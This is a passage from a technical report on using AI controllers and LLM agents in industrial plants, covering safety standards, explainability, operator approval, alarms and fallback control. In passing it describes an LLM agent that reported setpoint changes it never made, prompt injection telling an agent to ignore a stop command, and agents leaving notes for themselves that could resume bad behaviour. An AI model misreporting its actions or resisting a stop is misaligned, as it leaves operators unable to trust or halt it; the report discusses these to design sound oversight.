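A second copy of the model offers little protection, since it will make the same mistake on the same input. Even models with different designs can share weaknesses, and TR 5469 notes that an input crafted to fool one often fools others. Suggested remedies include different development teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors. The standards deal most precisely with random hardware errors, but these are a smaller concern for neural networks, which tolerate them fairly well.

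### Where the AI sits

TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in designing a safety function. It offers an example of a classification scheme that divides these into usage levels. Applied to the vessel, they are:

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | A model decides when to open the vent |
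| A2 | In the safety system, without automated decisions | A model looks for faults in the trip's sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | An LLM writes the trip's program |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | An LLM suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | An AI sets the level and so changes how often the trip must act |
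| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it | A model forecasts maintenance from exported data |

The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet the existing standards, as a simple linear formula might if engineers chose and understood its coefficients. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but extra design and testing methods can make up for the shortfall. For Class III, ISO and IEC knew of no adequate methods when they published the report.

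An AI controller outside the SIS belongs at Level C, not Level D, if its bad setpoints can cause demands on the trip. The scheme offers no accepted way to use Class III technology at Level C. Companies therefore need evidence about the controller even when the trip is fully separate. The scheme allows a model to keep learning during operation only at Level D. An LLM agent that set the vessel's level would probably fall into Class III today, although the report doesn't classify LLM agents.

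ISO and IEC are developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety experts on its page for the guidance part, *Artificial intelligence*. DIN, the German standards body, still lists the requirements part as a project in its own *Artificial intelligence*. The examples part had reached a committee draft, and comments on it closed on April 11, 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. None of the three parts appears to have been published by early December 2026, so a company that wants to put AI in a safety function still has no finished international standard for doing so.

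### What a clean operating record can prove

A company that can't fully specify a model's behaviour might cite the model's operating record instead. The rule used earlier for trials also applies to operating hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate, n hours without one give a 95% upper bound on that rate of about 3/n per hour.

| Hours without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound per hour |
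|---|---|
| 840, the length of the 35-day run at Yokkaichi | 0.0036 |
| 35,040, or four years | 0.000086 |
| 300,000, or about 34 years | 0.00001 |
| 3,000,000, or about 342 years | 0.000001 |

The SIL 1 band for continuous operation runs from 0.000001 to 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour. Even four years without a failure gives an upper bound on the failure rate that is more than eight times the top of that band. The controller at Yokkaichi may well be much safer than that bound, but its operating hours alone can't show it. ENEOS never assigned its AI a safety function, so the controller never had to meet the SIL 1 figure.

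The calculation also assumes that the model and its operating conditions stay the same. ENEOS installed a new version after the 35-day run, so strictly the count for that version starts again from zero. The four years include shutdowns, when the controller was presumably idle. The calculation also requires someone to recognise every dangerous failure. A bad command during calm conditions might do no harm and go unnoticed, but the same command during an upset could overfill a vessel.

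Pooling hours from several plants would help. Ten identical controllers could accumulate 300,000 hours in about three and a half years, if their conditions were similar to those in which the company wanted to rely on them. But if none of the ten went through a severe upset, the extra hours would provide little evidence of how the model behaves in one.

The record matters even when the AI has no safety function. A bound of 0.000086 dangerous failures per hour is about 0.75 a year, while Beedle uses 0.1 a year for an ordinary control loop. HSE expects companies to support a control system's failure rate with experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data. Until a company has such evidence for its AI, it should assume a higher rate than for an ordinary loop when it designs the trip.

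### Should an AI make safety decisions?

CISA and its partners state that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT. They warn that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that it can give operators plausible but false information. This is right for the vessel, because a pressure trip only has to compare a number with a limit, and an LLM would do that more slowly and less reliably than a simple circuit.

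It is unclear how much AI beyond LLMs the agencies meant by "AI such as LLMs". They define some safety instrumented systems as AI that does not use machine learning, so they can't have meant to exclude everything they call AI.

The case for learned models is better when the hazard is hard to measure, such as a person being near a robot or a press. A light beam across the entrance stops the machine for pallets as well as people, so if pallets pass all day, staff have a reason to bypass it. A camera with a trained model could stop the machine only for people, and could cover areas where a fence or beam would get in the way of the work. If the alternative is an operator who watches for people, the model may not need to be very reliable to do better. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to take the correct action is one in ten, and its best figure is one in a hundred.

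The evidence would still have to be extensive. "Detect every person" is too vague a requirement, since people may crouch, carry boxes, use wheelchairs or stand half hidden behind a machine. TR 5469 calls for test data that cover each identified hazard and its reasonable variations, and for results that stay stable when the input changes slightly. The size of the test set should follow from the target failure rate. Rare but dangerous situations may need to appear more often in the data than in real life, in proportion to their risk.

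Suppose ten people an hour enter the machine's danger zone. This is far more than one demand a year, so the per-hour column applies. To stay below the top of the SIL 1 band, the system may miss no more than one person in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three million entries without a miss, by the same rule of 3/n, and SIL 2 would take 30 million. Successive video frames of one person don't count as separate entries, because a model that misses someone in one frame will often miss them in the next. The test conditions would also have to match the factory's, including its lighting, work clothes and dirty lenses. Besides detection, the camera, the computer and the brake all have to work.

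Few companies could collect that much evidence for one machine, though a manufacturer might across thousands of installations. Until then, a company can allow the AI to stop the machine but not to prevent or cancel a stop triggered by the fence switch or light beam. The conventional protection must be sufficient by itself, and the company should claim no risk reduction for the AI. A false detection interrupts production. If the AI misses a person, the original protection still covers them, provided that nobody has removed the fence or begun to stand closer to the machine because the camera is there.

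## Explainability and controllability for operators

A well-designed trip protects a vessel even if nobody understands the AI, but operators have to work with the AI long before a trip acts. They accept or reject its proposals, look for the cause when something goes wrong, and decide when to take over. These tasks depend on explainability and controllability, and a plant can have either one without the other. Explainability is how well people can understand why the AI produced a particular output. Controllability is how well people and other equipment can limit, override or stop it in time.

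### What the explanation is for

At 05:00, the small tank's agent asks to raise the level setpoint from 60% to 68% and gives the reason "demand will rise at 06:00". Whether that explanation is enough depends on what the person reading it has to decide.

| Decision | Who decides, and how quickly | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accept this command? | The operator, in seconds or minutes | The readings behind the command and their quality, the expected level over the next hour, and what happens without the change |
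| What caused a fault? | Operators and maintenance staff, in minutes or days | Evidence for and against each possible cause, and a check that would tell the causes apart |
| Give the model wider authority? | The model's owner, over weeks | Results across many conditions, including upsets, and a list of conditions nobody has tested |

CISA and its partners distinguish explainability, which concerns individual decisions, from transparency, which concerns how the whole system works and how its developers built it. The operator at 05:00 needs to understand a particular decision, and last year's error rate doesn't help with that. The owner mostly needs transparency, because one sensible reason for a decision doesn't show how the model would behave with a missing forecast. The agencies encourage plants to explore explanation tools, but they call it "an open question" whether tools designed for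 AI developers would be adequate for OT.

### Readable rules

The most direct explanation is a rule that people can read. Engineers can write such rules, as with the tank's one-line controller, or a program can learn them from data. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (Amblard, Groll and colleagues, 2026) uses learned rules for ethylene oxidation, a reaction that can run away if cooling fails. No company had published detailed data from a real accident, so the researchers created failures in a commercial simulator, with 125 runs of each. Their program searched for a short set of rules that best separated the failures. One such rule might be "if the cooling water is hot and the reactor outlet is hot, cooling has failed, with probability 0.9". The learned rules outperformed two less readable methods, a random forest and a neural network.

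To keep rules short, the program sorts each reading into a coarse range such as low, normal or high. In the simplest version that Amblard and colleagues describe, "normal" runs from half to one and a half times the usual value. A pressure that is usually 2 bar would count as normal anywhere between 1 and 3 bar, so the rule would be easy to read but could hide a serious deviation. Narrower ranges reduce this problem but make the rules longer.

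Engineers can also fit readable rules to an opaque controller after training it. A linear model tree divides the plant's states into regions and fits a simple formula in each. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites two studies in which such trees produced explanations faster than SHAP, a common method that scores each input's influence on the output. But the tree only approximates the controller. If the two agree in 98% of past hours, the other 2% may be the hours of plant upsets, when operators most need an accurate explanation. Using the tree as the controller removes the mismatch but may reduce performance.

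### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the output. SHAP calculates the shares with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Imagine a model that opens the tank's valve to 40% under usual conditions and to 70% now, because the level is low and demand is high. Engineers run the model with each input changed alone:

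| Inputs given to the model | Valve opening |
|---|---|
| Usual level, usual demand | 40% |
| Low level, usual demand | 60% |
| Usual level, high demand | 45% |
| Low level, high demand | 70% |

The low level adds 20 points if it changes before demand does and 25 points if it changes afterwards, so its share is the average, 22.5. Demand's share, calculated the same way, is 7.5, and the two shares add up to the full 30 points.

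These numbers describe how the model uses its sensor readings, which may not match the real state of the tank. If the level sensor is stuck at a low value, the explanation still assigns 22.5 points to the level and looks just as reasonable. The numbers also depend on which conditions the engineers chose as "usual".

Different explanation methods can disagree about the same decision. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP with integrated gradients on a neural network that identifies faults in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used for decades. Integrated gradients moves the inputs gradually from a baseline to their current values and adds up the model's response to each. When the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, both methods gave the highest rankings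 to the reactor temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor and the cooling water flow, which makes sense.

The methods differed noticeably on four of the 20 faults. One was a change in the composition of a feed stream, which the network identified with 99% accuracy. SHAP gave most weight to the compressor's power and the separator's cooling water, while integrated gradients gave most to the reactor's cooling water. An operator could receive a correct diagnosis and still begin the search at the wrong equipment. Gravanis and colleagues suspect that SHAP was more informative here, because the variables it weighted most had moved further from normal.

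Automatic control makes attributions harder to interpret. In the Tennessee Eastman process, the controls counteract most disturbances by adjusting the reactor, so reactor variables can look important when the fault lies elsewhere. When the tank's PLC opens the valve further to make up for an inlet pipe narrowed by scale, the valve position might receive the highest score even though the valve is only responding to the fault.

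For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, attributing one valve movement to its inputs does not explain the movement's effect on the level an hour later. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) found earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning incorrect or incomplete, and developed a way to attribute the controller's performance instead. Even a correct attribution may not help control room operators much. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of AI for factory work, data scientists can interpret attribution scores, but workers on the factory floor can rarely act on them.

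### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation compares what the AI did with an alternative. Operators already reason this way when they ask what will happen if they leave a valve alone. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers such questions about a controller for four connected tanks, which share water from two pumps, so water sent to one is unavailable to another. An LLM translates the operator's question into a request for an analysis tool. The tool simulates the alternative action, and the LLM explains how the outcome differs.

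The alternative can be a specific pump setting, a different controller or a style such as "more cautious". For a cautious version, the system moves only part of the way to each new command:

new setting = last setting + α × (original command − last setting)

With a smoothing factor of α = 0.5, each step covers half the remaining distance, so a jump in pump voltage from 4 to 6 becomes 5, then 5.5, then 5.75. The operator can compare the water levels under the sudden and gradual changes. The system can also break down the controller's expected reward by objective and by time, which might show that the controller allows a small error in one tank now to avoid a larger one in another later.

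This is the best of the four methods for deciding on a single command, because it shows the consequences of accepting and rejecting it. However, the answer is only as accurate as the simulator. If the simulator closes the larger tank's inlet instantly but the real valve takes 20 seconds, the forecast level could be 0.1 m too low. The LLM can also choose the wrong tool, and the operator then gets a correct answer to a different question. With GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool.

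### An LLM's written reasons

An LLM agent can give a fluent reason for any command it proposes. It generates that reason the same way it generates any other text, so the reason can be convincing without describing what led to the command.

One way to limit the damage an LLM can do is to let it explain decisions but not make them. Klymenko (2026), in *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, did this for 260 simulated incidents involving a tank level or a vessel temperature. Conventional detectors decided whether the process had changed, the instrument had failed or something had corrupted the reading in transit. Four LLMs running on local hardware then put the decision into words. Fixed code rejected any explanation that named a different cause, used a number absent from the evidence or recommended a check that did not fit the cause. A standard text replaced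 rejected explanations.

The LLMs followed the rules in 1,296 of 1,300 explanations. But the detectors had chosen the wrong cause in 26 incidents, and every accepted explanation of those incidents repeated the mistake. The rules prevent the LLM from contradicting the detectors, so a clear explanation is not evidence that the detectors are right. Klymenko rated 50 accepted explanations by hand and judged 46 faithful to the evidence. Two of the 50 had passed the number check because they quoted a real figure, 40 seconds, but they gave it as the duration of a stuck reading when it was the time the detectors took to decide.

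When Klymenko asked the LLMs to find the cause themselves from the same evidence, they were right in 47% to 59% of incidents, compared with 90% for the detectors. The best LLM corrected nine of the detectors' 26 mistakes but got 89 of the 234 incidents the detectors got right wrong. These were small models, and larger ones would probably do better. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tested seven more capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman process. Alone, they identified 64.7% of faults. They reached 77.4% when the prompt included a simple statistical model's diagnosis, but the statistical model alone scored 83.3%.

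The main problem was that the LLMs often failed to use correct diagnoses from the statistical model. They kept a wrong answer in 140 of 295 cases where the statistical model could have corrected them, and adopted its wrong answer in only 15 of 99. At least one source was right in 92.8% of cases, so an operator who sees only the LLM's summary may miss a correct diagnosis. The screen should therefore show the statistical model's diagnosis next to the LLM's and mark any disagreement.

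The diagnosis agent in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant produces more useful text, which ranks possible faults, lists evidence for and against each, and suggests checks to distinguish them. Vyas and Mercangöz stress that the result is still an inference. An operator can test it by looking at a pump or reading a local gauge, and well-written reasoning is no substitute for that check.

### A trial with factory workers

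*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested AI explanations on people doing their own jobs. In the first experiment, a whole shift of 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 product images. Every worker saw a reference picture of a good product and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of where the AI had located a possible defect. The second experiment made the same comparison, between a score alone and a score with a heatmap, with 113 US radiologists who each reviewed 50 chest X-rays.

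| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The AI alone reached a balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to good and defective items, of 95.6% on the products. Workers who saw only the AI's score would have done better by always following it. Of the workers who also saw heatmaps, nearly three quarters beat the AI. Workers with heatmaps took about five seconds an image, no longer than those without.

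Heatmaps improved the radiologists' overall accuracy but made them follow the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A plant that measured only overall accuracy would not notice its operators following wrong advice more often. The heatmap probably helped the factory workers catch errors because it showed them where to check for themselves whether a part was missing. A bar chart of SHAP scores gives a tank operator nothing independent to check. The closest equivalent to the heatmap would be a prompt to check a second level gauge.

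Inspecting a picture is also easier than judging a command before it takes effect. Evidence from control rooms is more limited. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) had 41 people, mostly chemical engineering students, handle faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Those with AI advice had smaller pupils during critical alarms, a sign of lower mental load. Heart rate, skin temperature and sweating showed no significant difference. Lower effort is welcome during a fault, but it could also mean that people were checking less.

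### Can people control what they do not understand?

Some engineers argue that people cannot responsibly control a system they don't understand, because they can't tell a clever action from a faulty one. Others reply that tight limits and a tested override protect the plant even if the model is opaque.

A neural network might set the small tank's level setpoint to 68% without anyone being able to explain why. The command gate passes only values from 50% to 75%, in steps of up to 5 points, and a separate interlock shuts the inlet at 90%. Before start-up, engineers can hold the tank at each end of the permitted range, move between them at the fastest permitted rate and watch the equipment. They then know how far the network can push the level, even if they can't explain its choices.

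Limits are weaker against hazards nobody listed, such as the overheated pump motor described earlier. If an attribution showed that the network kept changing the setpoint because of noise in a flow meter, engineers could fix the meter before the motor failed. Operators also need to know when to use the override. At Yokkaichi, they phoned to ask before stopping an AI whose actions surprised them. A plant can make this decision easier by basing the stopping conditions on the process, so that operators can apply them without understanding the network. For example, they could stop the AI if the level passes 77% or the setpoint changes direction more than four times in a shift.

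Now consider a controller that anyone can understand. It protects a compressor from surge, in which gas briefly flows backwards and shakes the machine, by opening a recycle valve when flow is low:

valve opening = 2 × (70% − measured flow)

At 60% flow, the formula opens the valve to 20%. If the flow meter sticks at 80%, the formula gives a negative number and the valve stays shut while the real flow collapses. Any operator could explain the failure afterwards, but none could prevent it, because the compressor surges within about a second. The readable formula would help only if an engineer reviewing it beforehand asked what a stuck meter would do.

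During operation, the case for limits is stronger than the case for understanding the model. Where a wrong command could hurt someone, a plant should not accept an explanation in place of a limit or an independent trip. The case for understanding is stronger before the plant closes the loop or gives a model more authority, and unexplained behaviour at that stage is a good reason to wait. ENEOS took this approach when it sent a model back to training because its behaviour was hard to explain.

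### Human approval and working closed loops

CISA and its partners advise plants to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in AI systems. The controllers at Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Google's data centres all work in closed loop, which does not necessarily conflict with the advice, since it calls for limits rather than a ban. The argument about delay is odd, because a person usually takes longer than the software.

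Adjustments at Yokkaichi were about 15 minutes apart, so operators would have had time to approve each one. But at a minute each, the approvals would have cancelled roughly all the expected labour saving. A closed loop was reasonable there because of the long advisory stage and the protections outside the model. Operators decided whether the AI should run at all, and they could still stop it.

The agencies also describe a compromise for AI that updates control logic, in which safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state can trigger a human decision. Applied to setpoints, this could let the small tank's agent act alone between 55% and 70% and require approval outside that range or when two level gauges disagree. The operator would then get a few requests a week that deserve attention. Krans and Idzikowski expect human oversight to persist in high-risk settings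 however well engineers validate an agent, because mathematical models that work in normal conditions can break down at physical extremes. This is a good reason to involve people at the edges of the operating envelope, if the process leaves them enough time.

### When approval comes too late

The larger tank described earlier reaches its limit 100 seconds after full inflow begins, and its valve takes 20 seconds to respond. Suppose an LLM agent takes 28 seconds to propose closing the inlet, the time GPT-5 nano needed with fixed rules in the *OperAItor* tests. The time left for the operator is:

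time to limit − AI's decision time − valve delay = 100 − 28 − 20 = 52 s

In those 52 seconds, the operator has to notice the request, read it, compare the level with another gauge and click. If a phone call delays the click until a minute after the request appears, the valve responds at 108 seconds, when the level is already 2.54 m, over the 2.5 m limit.

Here, requiring approval makes the tank less safe because it delays closing the inlet, which would protect it. A request to open the inlet can wait, because if nobody answers, the valve stays shut and the plant loses some production. The approval rule should therefore depend on the direction of a command as well as its size. The gate could pass inlet closures at once and hold openings until a person approves them. If neither direction is clearly safe, as when closing a cooling valve protects one vessel and overheats another, an approval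 rule cannot keep the plant safe, and conventional control or the SIS has to act.

An approval can also go out of date. The agent might ask to keep the inlet fully open when the level is 2.0 m, which the gate permits. If the operator accepts a minute later, the level will have reached 2.3 m and the delay-adjusted limit will have fallen to 0.02 m³/s, less than half the full flow. The gate therefore has to check the command again after the operator approves it.

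### Routine acceptance

Even when the operator has plenty of time, approval works only if they examine each proposal. An agent that makes a proposal every 15 minutes produces 32 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 200 is wrong, the operator sees a wrong one only about every six shifts, and it is easy to stop checking after accepting some 200 good ones.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a 2026 paper on AI in safety-critical engineering work, cites a review which found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it. The paper adds that a record of human acceptance does not show that the accepted output was correct. The evidence is more mixed in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), where nine of the collected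 studies reported automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work they knew. Control room operators may therefore resist bad advice better than the average test subject. But a 35-minute experiment like the one at Siemens cannot show how carefully operators will check proposals after months of good ones.

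Screen design can also affect whether operators correct the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If operators can accept a setpoint with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the design encourages them to accept. Rejection should also take one click, with the reason added later.

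Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* notes that richer explanations can increase trust and overreliance even when they are wrong. It reports better results when people form their own judgement before seeing the AI's. For the tank, the operator could enter an expected setpoint before the screen shows the AI's figure and any difference. Operators will not do this carefully 32 times a shift, so a plant should reserve it for larger changes.

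People can also trust an AI too little. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* used a simulated chemical plant task. Participants estimated the reliability of a highly reliable aid at about 75%, well below its true level, and seeing it fail lowered their opinion further. An operator who rejects sound advice may waste steam or miss an early warning.

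The trial by Senoner and colleagues gives a rough idea of how well operator approval protects against AI errors. Factory workers without heatmaps missed about one wrong AI output in seven, while those with heatmaps missed one in 32 and radiologists with heatmaps missed one in two. HSE's typical figure for operator error, one in ten, is within that range. A plant can measure its own rate by adding wrong proposals to simulator training. If operators catch only 12 of 20, managers should not count on approval to stop a dangerous command.

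### One real fault among 433 alarms

Advisory AI can overload operators even though it sends no commands. Consider a fault detector that checks a pump once a minute for 30 days. It catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy checks. One real fault occurs, and it appears in a single check:

number of checks = 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200  
false alarms = 43,199 × 0.01 ≈ 432  
real alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99  
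share of alarms that are real = 0.99 / (432 + 0.99) ≈ 0.2%

The operators get about 14 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, investigating them takes 36 hours a month. Operators who start dismissing the alarms will almost certainly miss the fault, but dismissing them is a reasonable response to a badly designed alarm, and telling operators to be more vigilant will not reduce their workload. Adding a persuasive explanation to each false alarm could make the investigations longer.

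Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more faults. Even a detector that never missed a fault would leave the share of alarms that are real at 0.2%. With a false alarm rate of 0.01%, there would be about four false alarms a month, and nearly one alarm in five would be real. Another option is to raise an alarm only after three positive checks in a row. This would cut false alarms to about one every two years if errors were independent. It would also miss any fault that lasted less than three minutes. In practice, errors often persist, and a drifting vibration sensor can give a false positive every minute for an hour, so engineers need to test the rule on the plant's own records.

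CISA and its partners advise plants to compare a system's false positives with the base rate of true positives. In their fictional generator example, they also require false alarms to be rare and to come with context. A buyer should ask the vendor how many false alarms to expect each month at the plant's checking rate, because a detector that produces 432 false alarms could still be described as "99% accurate".

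## Stopping the AI and running the plant without it

Switching off an AI stops it from sending new commands, but its last command stays in force. In the earlier example, a stuck flow meter led the model to change the small tank's level setpoint to 95%, and the PLC opened the inlet fully. Suppose an operator shuts down the model's server five minutes later, with the level at 65%. The PLC still has the 95% setpoint, so it keeps filling the tank. The alarm sounds 15 minutes later and the interlock closes the inlet about ten minutes after that, as they would have if the operator had left the AI running.

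To make the tank safe, someone or something also has to replace the setpoint. The right replacement depends on the equipment. The tank can go back to 60%, while a reactor's cooling valve may need to open fully. Before giving the AI control, engineers should choose a replacement for every command it can send, because the night shift will have little time to work one out.

Stopping an AI can also interrupt a series of actions. If the AI has closed the main line to a filter but not yet opened the bypass, the flow is cut off. The fallback control therefore needs a way to continue or reverse the series from every intermediate step.

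### Handing over to fallback control

Replacing one controller with another can itself disturb the process. Imagine that the AI sets the tank's inlet valve directly, as the controller at Yokkaichi does with its two valves. The valve is 48% open, the level is 58% and the setpoint is 60%. The fallback is the tank's usual rule, with its fixed 40% replaced by an adjustable bias, b:

valve opening = b + 10 × (setpoint − level)

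With b at 40%, the fallback's first command would be 60%, and the valve would jump by 12 points. The tank would hardly notice, but a similar jump in a distillation column could upset the product for hours. Control engineers avoid it with bumpless transfer, which sets the bias so that the fallback starts from the current valve position:

b = 48% − 10 × (60 − 58) = 28%

If the bias b stayed at 28%, the level would settle at 58.8%. The integral term of a PID controller responds to lasting error, so it slowly moves the bias back to 40% and the level to 60%.

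The full handover has five steps:

| Step | At the tank | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The command gate has received no valid command for three minutes | The valve stays at 48% and nobody knows why |
| Revoke | The gate rejects new AI commands and deletes any that are waiting | A delayed command arrives after the handover and overrides the fallback |
| Match | The fallback sets its bias to 28% | The valve jumps to 60% |
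| Transfer | The PLC starts using the fallback's output | Two controllers move the valve, or none does |
| Confirm | The operator checks the valve position, the level and which controller is active | The screen shows "fallback" while the AI can still write to the valve |

The valve is frozen between revoking and transferring, and how long that is acceptable depends on its position. At 48% open, the level rises by about 0.13 percentage points a minute and would take 165 minutes to reach the alarm at 80%. With the valve fully open, the level would reach the alarm in 22 minutes.

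Matching is a mistake when the AI's last command caused the problem. If the valve is fully open and the level has reached 79%, the matching formula gives a bias of 290%. The fallback would start with the valve fully open and close it only gradually, so the level could climb past the alarm towards 85%. The ordinary rule, without matching, would shut the valve at once. The fallback should therefore match the AI's output only if the process is inside the operating envelope and the last command was within its limits. Otherwise it should go straight to a safe value and accept the jump.

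### Who or what may stop the AI

| Trigger | Who or what acts | First response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator decision | Any operator, without asking permission | Fallback control | Operators may hesitate, as they did at Yokkaichi |
| Lost communication | A timer in the gate or the PLC | A short freeze, then fallback control | Messages can continue after the model has failed |
| Drift threshold | Monitoring software outside the model | Fallback control, with the AI in advisory mode | Errors build up slowly, so the limit is hard to set |
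| Suspected intrusion | A preset rule or security staff for the AI's connection; the operator for the equipment | A blocked connection, then local or manual control | The intruder may have altered the fallback too |

A watchdog is a timer for lost communication that runs out unless a new message resets it. Only a valid command based on recent sensor readings should reset the timer, because a simple "still running" signal from a separate program on the AI's server can continue for hours after the model has frozen.

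A suspected intrusion is the hardest case because an intruder who reached the AI through the control network could also have changed the DCS, which is the usual fallback. Operators should compare DCS readings with local gauges before they rely on the system. Time is also short. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites a security firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. A night shift could easily spend that long trying to reach a manager.

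The FBI advises organisations to decide in advance which protections act automatically, who may act without waiting and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service. Its main example is a customer portal, where ending a session puts nobody in physical danger. In a plant, a preset rule can safely cut the AI's connection if the fallback works without the AI. A preset rule should not restart a PLC that is holding a valve in position unless engineers have checked what the valve would do during the restart.

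None of these stops should pass through the AI. If the stop button sends an LLM agent a message telling it to stop, the model processes that message like any other text. The message may have to wait until the model finishes its current decision, and an attacker may already have used prompt injection to tell the agent to ignore it. A stop button on the vendor's website does not work if the internet connection fails.

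A better arrangement is a physical switch wired to the PLC. The PLC reads the switch on every scan and ignores whatever the AI sends when the switch is in the fallback position. The AI must not have permission to change that part of the PLC's program. Engineers should test the switch with the AI's server unplugged and again with the server sending commands as fast as it can. The AI's report that it has stopped does not confirm that it has, because one of the agents Joo and Kim tested reported setpoint changes it had never made.

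### An AI that decides whether to reboot a process

Some researchers want another AI to respond to intrusions. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent, which is not an LLM, to defend a small network with two operator screens, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks. All the equipment, including the tanks, was software running in containers.

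Every 30 seconds the agent receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the network's zones, three for traffic between the office network and each supervisory computer, and two for traffic to and from the PLCs. It then either does nothing or resets one of the three computers, one of the two tank processes, or everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its network address and passwords, which removes the intruder's access but can interrupt operations.

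The agent never observes the intruder directly. The best version keeps 500 guesses about the state of the network and updates them with each new set of packet counts. To link these counts to attacks, Le and Stadler recorded 14 days of traffic, divided into 40,000 periods. Learning how the counts depend on the full state of the network would have taken about 100 million periods, or roughly 95 years, so they modelled only how the counts depend on the attacker's current action. The agent then trained for about an hour in a faster simulation.

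In Le and Stadler's tests against three kinds of attacker, the best version of the agent performed almost as well as one that could see everything the attacker did. But Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, points out that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves. A real plant would not have an accurate model of its next intruder, and Le and Stadler did not test the agent on other networks or types of attack.

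What the agent treats as a good decision depends on costs that the researchers chose:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| A corrupted tank process, for each 30-second period | 10 |
| Resetting a tank process | 3 |
| Resetting a supervisory computer | 2 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |

Let p be the probability that an attacker has corrupted a tank process. Looking one period ahead, a reset is worthwhile if 10p is greater than 3, so if p is above 30%. If the corruption would otherwise last five minutes, or ten periods, the condition becomes:

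100p > 3, so p > 3%

At these costs, rebooting the process would make sense even if 96 in every 100 reboots were unnecessary. That may be acceptable for a water tank. If the reboot interrupted the cooling of a reactor and had a cost of 500 on the same scale, the same evidence would never justify it. The costs also don't change with the state of the process, although a reboot is far more dangerous during an upset. Resetting everything would also blank both operator screens at once.

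Le and Stadler state that their work does not yet consider operational safety and assumes that resets take effect immediately. They measured total cost but did not report how often the agent rebooted a healthy process, which is the first thing a plant manager would ask. For now, the most useful part for a plant is the running estimate of how far an intruder has got. Pogorelec notes that, without any reinforcement learning, a console could show the probability that someone has broken into each computer. An operator could then decide whether the process can tolerate a reboot.

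### Returning to a known good state

Once fallback control has steadied the process, staff can repair the AI without hurrying. They should return both the equipment and the software to a known good state, with levels and flows steady and every setpoint, alarm threshold, interlock setting and PLC program matching its approved version. Restoring only the model would not undo changes the agent had already made to the plant, such as raising an alarm threshold.

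Staff should copy the evidence before they restore anything. A reboot clears a computer's working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder or of the text the agent was using. If the process is in danger, staff should reboot first and accept the loss of that evidence. They will have to do this less often if the plant has a reliable fallback.

The backup also has to predate any changes an intruder made. If an intruder changed the agent's settings on March 3 and staff discovered it on March 20, a backup from March 15 would restore the intruder's changes. Staff also need to delete any notes or scheduled tasks that the agent left for itself, because a clean model could read the notes and resume the same behaviour.

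Good records limit how much of the AI has to be shut down. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations that cannot establish the scope of an AI incident may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. If the gate's log shows that the agent wrote only to the tank's setpoint, operators can leave the AI running on the plant's other units, as long as it does not use the same faulty model or stolen password there.

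Before the AI gets its authority back, the owner could require that:

- engineers have found the cause and repeated the test that would have caught it
- the model, prompt and settings match the approved versions, and the passwords are new
- the process has stayed inside the operating envelope for 24 hours
- the operators on shift know what changed and have tried the stop switch

The AI should return in advisory mode first. When it resumes control, its first command should start from the current valve position, because conditions may have changed a lot since its last command.

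### Keeping the ability to run by hand

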